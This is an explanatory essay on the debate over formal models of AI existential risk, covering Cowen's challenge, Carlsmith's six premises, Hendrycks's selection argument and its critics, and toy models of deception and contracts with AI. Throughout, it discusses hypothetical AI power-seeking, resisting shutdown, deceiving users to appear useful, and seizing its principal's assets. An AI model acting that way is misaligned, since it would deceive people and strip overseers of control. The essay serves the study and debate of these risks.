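# Economists and AI catastrophe: the demand for a formal model and the debates around it

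## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

In 2023 several economists asked the researchers and writers who warn that artificial intelligence could kill everyone for a formal model of how that would happen. Epidemiologists, climate scientists and economists set out their work as equations that outsiders can inspect, whereas the people who feared AI had mostly written essays, books and philosophical arguments. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, pressed hardest for a model. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued in a paper that natural selection probably favours AI systems over humans, and he put the probability of doom above 80 percent. "I would find an actual model very useful", Cowen replied in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). The same month Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded that his field had not tried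 hard enough to set out its arguments in formal papers. But in a comment reprinted on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution (2023), he doubted that a formal model "would shed much light".

The standard term for the feared outcome is existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything that matters. A person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe is half-jokingly called their p(doom).

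### The case for catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) set out the case as six premises. Two of the ideas behind it come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known author of the warnings, had already condensed his own version into a numbered list, which the economist Bryan Caplan published on his blog in March 2016. The combined argument is as follows.

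1. Someone builds very capable AI. Carlsmith has in mind systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and those plans rest on a fairly accurate picture of what gaining or keeping power would achieve. Such systems would be useful, so companies and governments have strong reasons to build them.

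2. The goals of such a system could be almost anything. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at finding means and have no end except to calculate the digits of pi. ("Goal" here describes what the system's planning steers towards, and implies nothing about feelings.) The thesis concerns what is possible. It leaves open which goals engineers are likely to produce.

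3. Most goals reward gaining power and avoiding shutdown. A machine that someone has switched off calculates no more digits, and a machine with more computers calculates more of them. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence, and his list of widely useful sub-goals includes survival, keeping one's present goals unaltered, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. No hatred of people comes into it. In Yudkowsky's version, people consist of atoms that the machine could use for something else.

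4. Training may not instil the goals that the makers intended. Making an AI system's aims match what its makers or users intend is the problem of alignment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper critical of the whole argument, describes two ways of failing at it. The makers may reward the wrong thing: researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to stand the red brick on end. Or the system may learn a goal that fits the training environment and fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, and in a new setting full of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

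5. The AI outstrips human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It could come about through open resistance by the systems. It could also come about passively, as people hand over one decision after another, a route that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its own definition.

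6. Nobody can undo the result. Engineers normally learn from failures and repair them. Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to a probe on its way to Neptune: the ground crew can send a software patch only if the antenna still works, and a flaw in the antenna is beyond reach. Carlsmith adds a contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it.

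Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in these ways but rejects the conclusion. He argues that even if power would help with most goals, it does not follow that most agents would seek it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many things, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument therefore needs a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He also notes that many of the standard examples of misdirected goals come from very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is decent evidence that a language model can represent what people want, but only weak evidence about what a far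 more capable planner would do, since Yudkowsky's list already included misaligned systems persuading their programmers that they were friendly.

Evidence from actual systems was partial in 2026. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* named three conditions for loss of control: the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives the opportunity. It reported early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control, and said that experts differ greatly on how likely such a loss is. By August the *Singapore Consensus* could cite AI systems that used limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. It classed this as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

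### What economists mean by a model

Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model. Most people keep theirs in their heads, where nobody can see the assumptions or check whether they are consistent. In a formal model, the modeller writes the assumptions down as equations or explicit probabilities, so other people can check what follows from them.

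Rodrik (2014), in *What Kind of (Social) Science Is Economics?*, describes economics as a collection of such models, each of which traces a cause through a particular mechanism. Strictly speaking, all of them are false because they simplify. Their results also differ, so an economist has to work out which model fits the case. For example, a minimum wage reduces employment in a model where many employers compete for workers, but need not do so in one where a single employer dominates the market. Rodrik does not think that a model needs mathematics in principle, but economists use mathematics because it makes the assumptions explicit and helps prevent mistakes in reasoning.

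The standard model of an epidemic, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick introduced in 1927, is a good example of the type. As *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* explains, it divides a large, closed population into people who can catch the disease (S), people who have it and can pass it on (I), and people who have recovered and are immune (R). Three equations describe how the shares change from day to day:

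$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-rI,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=rI$$

Here β measures how often people have contacts close enough to spread the disease, and r is the rate at which infected people recover. S and I are multiplied because new infections depend on how often infected people meet susceptible people.

A model like this has three uses, and much of the later argument about AI depends on distinguishing them. One is to make an argument's logic explicit. The second equation implies that infections grow only while βS is larger than r, so an outbreak starts to shrink while many people could still catch the disease. Anyone who doubts that conclusion has to say which assumption fails, such as that immunity lasts or that people mix evenly.

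Another job is to yield a number. The ratio β/r, which epidemiologists write as R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. From it *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games* derives the share of the population that must be immune before the disease can no longer persist:

$$p_c = 1-\frac{1}{R_0}$$

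The share is a half if R₀ is 2 and three quarters if R₀ is 4. A health ministry unsure of R₀ can try a range of values and see how much the answer changes. Epstein considers this a main advantage of explicit models over those that people only keep in their heads.

A model's remaining job is to make predictions that can be checked against data. Health agencies count cases weekly, so a modeller can estimate β and r from the start of an outbreak and compare the predicted curve with what happens next. A model that does one job well may still fail at another. Epstein's example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when the next one will strike.

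Researchers can partly test a model of human extinction from AI, even though there are no past cases to use as data. By Rodrik's account, economists check a model's conclusion, but also whether its critical assumptions hold, whether its mechanism operates as described, and whether its incidental predictions come true. For AI, researchers can test before any catastrophe happens whether systems acquire unintended goals in training or resist shutdown.

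Carlsmith's report does the first two jobs in a modest way. He states each premise as conditional on the ones before it, so that the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times\cdots\times P(6\mid 1,\ldots,5)$$

Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021 was about 5 percent by 2070, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. The inputs are his own judgements, and he called the result "highly-unstable". Multiplying the premises makes the result very sensitive to those judgements. Six premises at 90 percent each give 53 percent, while six at 60 percent each give less than 5 percent. Readers can see exactly where they disagree with Carlsmith, but the arithmetic doesn't show which inputs are better.

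### The people

Cowen thinks nobody can foresee where a technology as large as AI will lead. He calls this radical uncertainty, uncertainty so deep that no one can justify any probabilities. He has also proposed borrowing the principal–agent model, which economists use to study cases where one person hires another whose aims differ and whose actions the employer can only partly observe.

Two of his colleagues at George Mason are sceptics of other kinds. Robin Hanson mainly disputes how fast AI would advance. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, and it might be fast (days to months) or slow (years to decades). Yudkowsky has long argued for "foom", a takeoff both fast and local, in which one system outgrows the rest of the world. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would drive it. Hanson has argued against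 this since 2008, and he has written a book about a different future populated by emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. Caplan puts more weight on history and wants to know the base rate, meaning how often disaster has followed in similar past cases. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar, which is called choosing a reference class.

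Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish ask whether the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, reflects any expectation of transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They rely on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, includes extinction directly in his equations as a hazard rate, the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. How much of that risk a society should accept for faster growth depends heavily on risk aversion, which economists write as γ. It measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

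Most defenders of the warnings are not economists. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on alignment. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes a long, frequent newsletter on AI and has answered Cowen and other economists at length.

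### Chronology

- Late 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They meet for a live debate in June 2011.
- May 2012: Bostrom publishes the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses together.
- March 2016: Caplan asks why some nightmares about the future are more compelling than others, and prints Yudkowsky's answer.
- April 2021: Carlsmith releases his six-premise report.
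- January 2023: Halperin, Chow and Mazlish publish the interest-rate argument.
- March 2023: Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023).
- April 2023: Cowen asks Hendrycks for a model.
- May 2023: Cowen takes the challenge to *EconTalk*, the podcast of the economist Russ Roberts, and announces the episode in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023).
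- June 2023: Mowshowitz is Roberts's guest on EconTalk (2023).
- Autumn 2023: Jones circulates a growth model that includes the risk of extinction.
- May 2025: Cowen returns to the subject with a co-author, in Cowen and Balwit (2025), *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*
- February 2026: The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears.
- June 2026: Thorstad publishes his critique of the power-seeking argument.
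- August 2026: The *Singapore Consensus* appears in a new edition.

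## Tyler Cowen's case: nobody can foresee it, and nobody has modelled it

Cowen set out his position in two blog posts, in March and April 2023, and in a podcast interview that May. In the March post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he wrote that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". American dominance had kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology had upset their lives. He thought AI would end this technological calm, and he expected it to bring a great deal of bad but considerably more good.

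### Radical agnosticism

Cowen mainly compares AI to the printing press. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests it contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's time really foresaw these effects, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era knew where coal and oil would lead. People can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but Cowen thinks they cannot predict its medium- or long-term effects at all. An early human could reasonably have warned that fire might kill everyone in the camp, but people were still right to keep using it.

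Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" instead of arguing with forecasts of extinction on their own terms. By this he means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He still favours work on alignment, as he would work on improving any other technology, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

He also tries to explain why people who argue about AI for a long time end up frightened. Destruction is easier than creation, so it is easier to describe. A tolerable future depends on countless adjustments by people and institutions that nobody can list in advance. Someone who tries to imagine that future from scratch finds it harder and harder to see how everything would hold together, while the story of the disaster stays short and clear. At some point, Cowen writes, one's "inner Hayekian" has to take over, a reference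 to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how little any single mind can know about a whole society. The bias Cowen describes is plausible, and it is a reason to discount the confidence of people who have argued themselves into alarm, but it doesn't show which of their premises is false.

Cowen himself raises the objection that nobody would board a plane under radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old calm is ending with or without AI, in part as Ukraine and Taiwan strain American dominance. He argues that AI at least brings some benefits with the upheaval, such as cheaper intelligence, help against other existential risks and a somewhat longer period of American leadership. He sees no case for waiting until China shapes the technology, and he thinks international agreement is out of reach.

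This argument rules out a standstill, but many people who fear AI want something between a standstill and full speed, such as stricter conditions for the most capable systems. Cowen's remarks about China and diplomacy are also medium-term forecasts, of the kind he says nobody can make. Scott Alexander criticised Cowen's reasoning at the time, and the two exchanged replies, as Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*.

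### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

The April post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, responds to one argument for doom. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three, because companies will use many different systems, developers will base new ones on old ones, and customers will adopt some more widely than others.

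He also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are faithful, it reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The trait becomes more common if the systems that have more of it leave more copies, and rarer if they leave fewer. Lewontin's conditions do not determine whether a given trait will become more common or rarer.

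Hendrycks worries about selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not it is intended. He argues that competition will favour it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's system has more options, so it tends to do better, and other firms copy it. An AI that is hard for its owners to switch off also outlasts one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks thinks developers are already trading safety for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas the deep-learning systems that overtook it are more capable and much harder to understand. He also doesn't expect AIs to evolve kindness towards people, because animals help relatives or others who can return the favour,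 and humans would be neither to a far more capable machine.

Cowen replied that a model of this process must include the people who choose which AIs to use. In the early days at least, AIs spread because users like and recommend them, just as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. People do not generally look for ruthless employees or research assistants, so it is unclear why they would look for ruthless software. Cowen allowed that the answer might vary with the context, and wondered whether finance bots would end the world. But he thought that why people would choose ruthless software was the main question, and that Hendrycks had hardly addressed it. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between selfishness and copying might be negative.

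Cowen found mostly two anecdotes on decentralised incentives. In one, people in Paris in 1908 gave a dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and the dog began pushing children in. In the other, the British in Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents began breeding cobras. Cowen asked how often dogs do this and called the cobra story "likely outright false".

Hendrycks's revised paper has a partial answer, which is that a system can also spread by only appearing useful. Developers reward AIs for answers that people judge to be true, so where people are wrong, they reward the AI for agreeing with them. A toy calculation, which neither man makes, shows how this bears on Cowen's assumption. Let an honest system leave one copy in each generation. A dishonest one looks better by a fraction b and leaves 1 + b copies, unless users catch it, which happens with probability q and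 ends its line. The dishonest system spreads if

$$(1-q)(1+b)>1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad q<\frac{b}{1+b}$$

If cheating makes a system look 10 percent better, users need to catch about one cheat in eleven per generation to stop it spreading. If it makes the system look 50 percent better, they need to catch one in three. Users choose the AI that pleases them in every case, as Cowen assumes, but whether cheating spreads depends on how well they detect it.

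### Breeding and blind selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich later made a point close to Cowen's in a peer-reviewed paper, *The Selfish Machine?*, which argues that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He needs only Lewontin's minimal conditions, which can be met regardless of who or what does the selecting, to show that it applies to AI, but his conclusion that AIs will be selfish relies on what blind selection does in the wild. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing.

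On this view, the cases differ in who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated while people decide which of them breed, and they "go feral" when they regain control of their own breeding. In a September 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich judged that AI was still domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Engineers also borrow ideas freely from rival systems and make large planned changes, whereas natural selection usually works on small, inherited variations. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality as people have bred dogs to fight.

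Hendrycks anticipates this objection in his appendix. He thinks that competition constrains human choices so tightly that the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little, because a firm picks the AI that keeps it in business, whatever it would ideally prefer. Boudry and Friederich respond with examples of industries in which competition and safety went together. Airlines became much safer while they competed for customers, because passengers cared about crashes and regulators set standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that even its makers understand it poorly. But they note that farmers bred plants for centuries without knowing about genes,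 and that the farmers' selection was still not blind in the relevant sense.

The airline comparison helps Boudry and Friederich only where failures are visible. Everyone hears of a plane crash, so q in the calculation above is close to one, but a system that tells its users what they want to hear may fail without anyone noticing. On deception, they reply that an AI which hides its selfishness from its selectors must already be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. This is a fair objection to the claim that selfish goals originate in evolution, but it is weaker if flawed training supplies those goals and selection only spreads them. Their paper also doesn't address Bostrom's argument, because they treat instrumental convergence as outside its scope.

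They do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs came to copy themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, the result could be gravely dangerous. Evolutionary biologists have taken up much the same distinction. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Müller and his colleagues warn that evolving AI might become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks the world is further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

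Neither side of this exchange supplied the formal model Cowen had asked for. Hendrycks cites the Price equation but never estimates its terms, and his critics also argue in words. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, shows why precision would help. It counts an AI as selfish if it helps people to build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. This behaviour may well reduce human control, but it is very different from resisting being switched off, and a model would need a separate variable for each.

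### What a contract with an AI would need

Cowen's other requirement was that a model should let humans write principal–agent contracts with AIs, again "at least for some while". He thought that if the AIs are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average payment and not how much it varies, people could perhaps get a "first-best result". This is the outcome the principal would get if they could observe the agent's effort perfectly. Cowen did not derive this, but the derivation is short.

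Suppose that the agent chooses an effort e, which costs it e²/2. The principal receives output y = e + ε, where ε is luck that averages zero, and sees y but not e. The average gain to the two of them together, e − e²/2, is greatest at e = 1, where it equals ½. To reach that point, the principal lets the agent keep all the output in return for a fixed fee F. On average the agent then gets

$$e-\frac{e^2}{2}-F$$

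The fee is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent chooses e = 1 in its own interest, without monitoring. If the agent has no better offer elsewhere, the principal can set F at ½ and collect the entire gain.

A risk-averse agent dislikes bearing all the luck, so the principal does better to pay a fixed sum plus a share s of the output. Under common simplifying assumptions (normally distributed luck, and a dislike of risk that does not change with wealth), the best share is

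$$s=\frac{1}{1+\rho\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the luck and ρ measures the agent's dislike of risk. The agent's effort also equals s. With ρσ² = 1, it works half as hard as it would in the first-best case. Cowen has this kind of result in mind when he says that risk-averse AIs would shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work. If they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and they would die out.

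This depends on conditions that hold for most human employees and might not hold for an advanced AI. The agent has to want what the principal pays. It has to be able to pay the fee in a bad year, when output falls short of F, but an AI owns nothing to pay with. Somebody has to enforce the contract, and the principal has to measure output correctly, since an agent that can forge y will put its effort into forging it.

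The agent must also be unable to take the principal's assets, and here a small extension of the model is useful. Let the AI have a chance p of seizing assets worth A to it, and let it get nothing if it fails. It will keep to the contract only if the contract leaves it at least pA. The job yields ½ in total, so the two sides can find acceptable terms only if

$$pA\le\tfrac12$$

If the assets are worth 10, no such terms exist once p is above 5 percent. A dishonest clerk faces the same temptation, but the clerk's chance of taking over the firm and escaping the police is tiny. The warnings about AI concern systems for which p is large. Cowen concedes, with his proviso about "some while", that his assumption covers only the period in which people remain the stronger party.

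Even so, the exercise supports his view that modelling would be worthwhile. He hoped that models might help find some "outs", and this one suggests three: limiting the assets an AI can reach, keeping its chance of success low, and watching for a rise in p.

### The missing models

In May, on EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen said that people who worry about AI need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state in response to an uncertain risk. He told Roberts that people who fear COVID or climate change can point to many models that researchers test against data, but that after some twenty years of serious discussion of AI, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes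 the passage and takes it up as a challenge.

Taken literally, this claim was too sweeping, since Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of his six premises in 2021. The claim is more defensible if "model" means a mechanism that researchers have tested against data. A commenter on the forum post built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds human oversight. He reported that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

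The published literature was thin as well. In the comment that Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Ngo also said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case for AI risk. His own paper was under review at a machine-learning conference. He aimed to establish power-seeking by misaligned AI as a credible hypothesis. Once people accept that, he argued, most would agree to make research on it a priority, whether they put the odds at 10 percent or 90. That is reasonable for research, which is cheap, but a government considering halting a whole industry has more need to know which figure is closer.

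Cowen made a similar point to Hendrycks, asking how secure and well validated a model should be before the director of a safety organisation announces a probability of doom above 80 percent. He also offered to talk Hendrycks down to 79 percent.

This suggests how Cowen can say both that nobody can foresee the outcome and that the worried ought to model it. He can require a model only from people who claim to know the outcome. Hendrycks published a high number, so he should give the reasoning behind it, while an agnostic who publishes no number doesn't have to. The model also doesn't have to be a forecast. The contract calculation above predicts nothing about AI, but it shows which conditions have to fail before the danger begins.

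But Cowen is not consistently agnostic. He calls every specific scenario "pretty unlikely" and expects the good to considerably outweigh the bad. Both are judgements of probability, and he offers no model for either. If people who worry about AI catastrophe have to justify their pessimism with a formal model, the same requirement applies to his optimism.

Cowen wants a model tested against data, but if the consequences of AI are unforeseeable, no one could build a model of extinction that passes such a test, whether or not the danger is real. The lack of one would then not be evidence about how large the danger is. A commenter on another copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge* made a similar point, using Hayek's phrase "pretense of knowledge" for any mathematical model at this stage. Another imagined someone asking, ten million years ago, for a tested model of how the descendants of chimpanzees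 might threaten those of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and no trend pointed to trouble. Anyone who foresaw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about the invention of weapons. Cowen's argument about the printing press implies that radical change is usually this hard to foresee. The missing model is therefore as good a reason to distrust a very low estimate of the risk as to distrust one of 80 percent.

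## The reply that the argument does not need equations

Some of the people Cowen challenged saw no need to build a model. They thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion from uncertainty, and that the main argument for danger was simple enough to state in words.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander answered the March post soon after it appeared, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023; MR is Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is concluding "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander thinks people had made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive, assuming it was far off because nobody knew the date.

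He asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they couldn't predict what it would do. He then identifies three possible ways to get from Cowen's uncertainty to a low probability.

One is the base rate. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI risk debate takes place, call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". The second count is inexact, because a population that evolves into a new species has not been exterminated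 by it. Alexander uses it only to show that the estimate depends on which reference class is chosen, and that Cowen had not argued for his choice.

Another possible method is to count scenarios, but the result depends on which scenarios someone lists. If the starship's visit could end in a hundred ways and only one of them kills us, this method puts the risk at 1 percent. Anyone can halve that figure by adding another hundred things that peaceful aliens might want, or raise it by listing a hundred ways to die.

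The last is to treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander's example is the start of the COVID pandemic, when doctors found no study of whether the virus spread between people. They said there was "no evidence" it did, and opposed precautions on that basis.

Alexander thinks that people who lack proof should make a best guess, usually starting from a base rate. For example, most substances do not cure cancer, so an untested drug probably doesn't either. Someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. Anyone who gives a different figure is claiming some knowledge and should say what it is. His own estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 33 percent. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that a survey suggested was typical of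 AI researchers.

The 50 percent rule has the same fault as counting scenarios. Suppose a ball is red, blue or green, and nothing else is known about it. If each colour gets 50 percent, the probabilities add up to 150 percent. For AI, the probability of extinction depends on how the outcomes are divided. It is a half if the outcomes are extinction and survival, but a third if survival under human control and survival without it count separately. So ignorance alone does not support any estimate, whether Alexander's 50 percent or Cowen's "pretty unlikely". One forum reader pointed out that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic as well as making pessimists more optimistic.

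Alexander's summary is also somewhat unfair to Cowen, who expected severe disruption and never promised that everything would be fine. Cowen argued for going ahead largely on the grounds that standing still was impossible, a claim Alexander hardly discussed.

### Mowshowitz on the burden of proof

Mowshowitz did discuss it, in a reply that goes through Cowen's post almost paragraph by paragraph. He agrees with much of the post. He thinks nearly all the inventions of the past ten thousand years were good, and so were most of the technologies that societies suppressed. He also considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable. He disagrees about AI that surpasses people, because earlier inventions were tools and such an AI could act by itself.

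He argues that people could have foreseen some effects of earlier technologies. An observer of the first humans to use fire could have predicted that they would multiply, control more and more of nature, and destroy much of what other animals need. That prediction is right, though it lacks dates and details and is much easier to make in hindsight. One of his readers added that an engineer can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. This is a good answer to Cowen, who allows that people can predict a technology's short-term effects, because a system escaping its operators' control is more like a meltdown than like a distant social consequence such as the Wars of Religion.

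Mowshowitz argues that people are going to build something that is more intelligent than they are, works faster and can be copied. Somebody will give it an ambitious goal, and people were already turning GPT models into agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps without supervision. Controlling the future helps with almost any ambitious goal, so a system that can take control will do so. He thinks most of the details could change without altering this conclusion.

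Cowen had put the burden of proof on the people who worry, whereas Mowshowitz thinks good outcomes need explaining. He argues that most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing people value, and that Earth suits humans because they have shaped it with no intelligent opponent. In his view, anyone who expects Earth to keep suiting humans should explain why humans would still be making the decisions.

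But engineers train a mind, test it and discard versions they dislike, rather than picking one at random from all possible minds. "Most possible minds" is a count of scenarios, like the one Alexander rejected, and it doesn't give a probability until someone says how training narrows the range.

A burden of proof is a rule about which mistake to risk. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. Drug regulators put it on the manufacturer. Cowen worries about losing freedom and enlarging the state to guard against an uncertain danger, whereas Mowshowitz worries about an irreversible mistake. They could agree that the risk was 5 percent and still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

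### Whether anyone could slow down

Mowshowitz would refuse to board the plane in Cowen's comparison even if he were 90 percent confident of a safe landing. If everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on the plane's safety first.

Mowshowitz conceded that AI would keep advancing and said he had no hope of preventing GPT-5, but he still thought delay was possible. He said AI companies were already holding some things back for safety reasons, doubted that China could do much more than imitate American systems, and considered international coordination difficult but not hopeless. He gave little more support for these political forecasts than Cowen had given for the opposite ones.

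Mowshowitz also separates what to do from what to expect. Suppose, he writes without endorsing the figures, that humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China builds it. Those odds might justify America racing to build it, but the risk would still be 50 percent, and he objects to treating it as undefined and "therefore almost zero".

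His figures can be taken a step further than he takes them. Suppose that slowing down for safety work would cut the American risk to 30 percent, but would give China a probability q of getting there first. Slowing down is then safer than a race that America is certain to win if

$$0.75q+0.30(1-q)<0.50,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad q<0.44$$

On these assumptions, America should slow down unless China's chance of overtaking it is above about 44 percent. If the safety work cut the risk only to 45 percent, that threshold would fall to about 17 percent. Cowen and Mowshowitz argued about China without estimating either its chance of overtaking America or the value of the extra time.

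### Predicting the winner without the moves

Mowshowitz is confident about the result but uncertain about the details, a pattern Yudkowsky described in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky cannot predict which moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will make against a weaker grandmaster, but he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city may be unable to guess any of the turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but still be confident of arriving.

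Yudkowsky says the passenger has to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, can plan well enough to do it, and knows the city. A reader of another copy of *Belief in Intelligence* contrasted Kasparov with a pinball machine. The odds of each bounce are enough to predict that the ball will end up at the bottom, but one can't predict that Kasparov will win from the odds of each of his moves unless one knows that he is trying to win.

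Unlike chess players, whose goals conflict under the rules of the game, people and an AI need not want incompatible things. The warnings about AI rely on instrumental convergence to explain why they would conflict, and Thorstad disputes that step.

Chess players also have an equation for predicting winners. Under the Elo rating system, the expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

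$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where R is a player's rating. The formula contains no moves at all, so a structural argument of this kind can be a formal model. But ratings come from the results of many games, and humanity has no record of contests with superior machines.

The formula also assumes that both players start with the same pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal played against the chess program Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. titotal is rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, which gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. With both bishops removed, titotal won about half. With only a rook removed, titotal needed about twenty games to get a draw and thirty more to get a win.

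The extra queen helped so much because titotal could trade pieces. Titotal's pieces were worth 39 points against Stockfish's 30, a 30 percent advantage that grows to 50 percent (27 against 18) once both sides have lost their bishops and knights. The extra rook stayed in a corner during the opening, when Stockfish did most of its damage.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The experiment shows that superior intelligence alone does not guarantee victory. It can't show how large humanity's advantage would need to be, as titotal says, because the real world also has secrets, new technology and betrayal. Those favour the more intelligent side.

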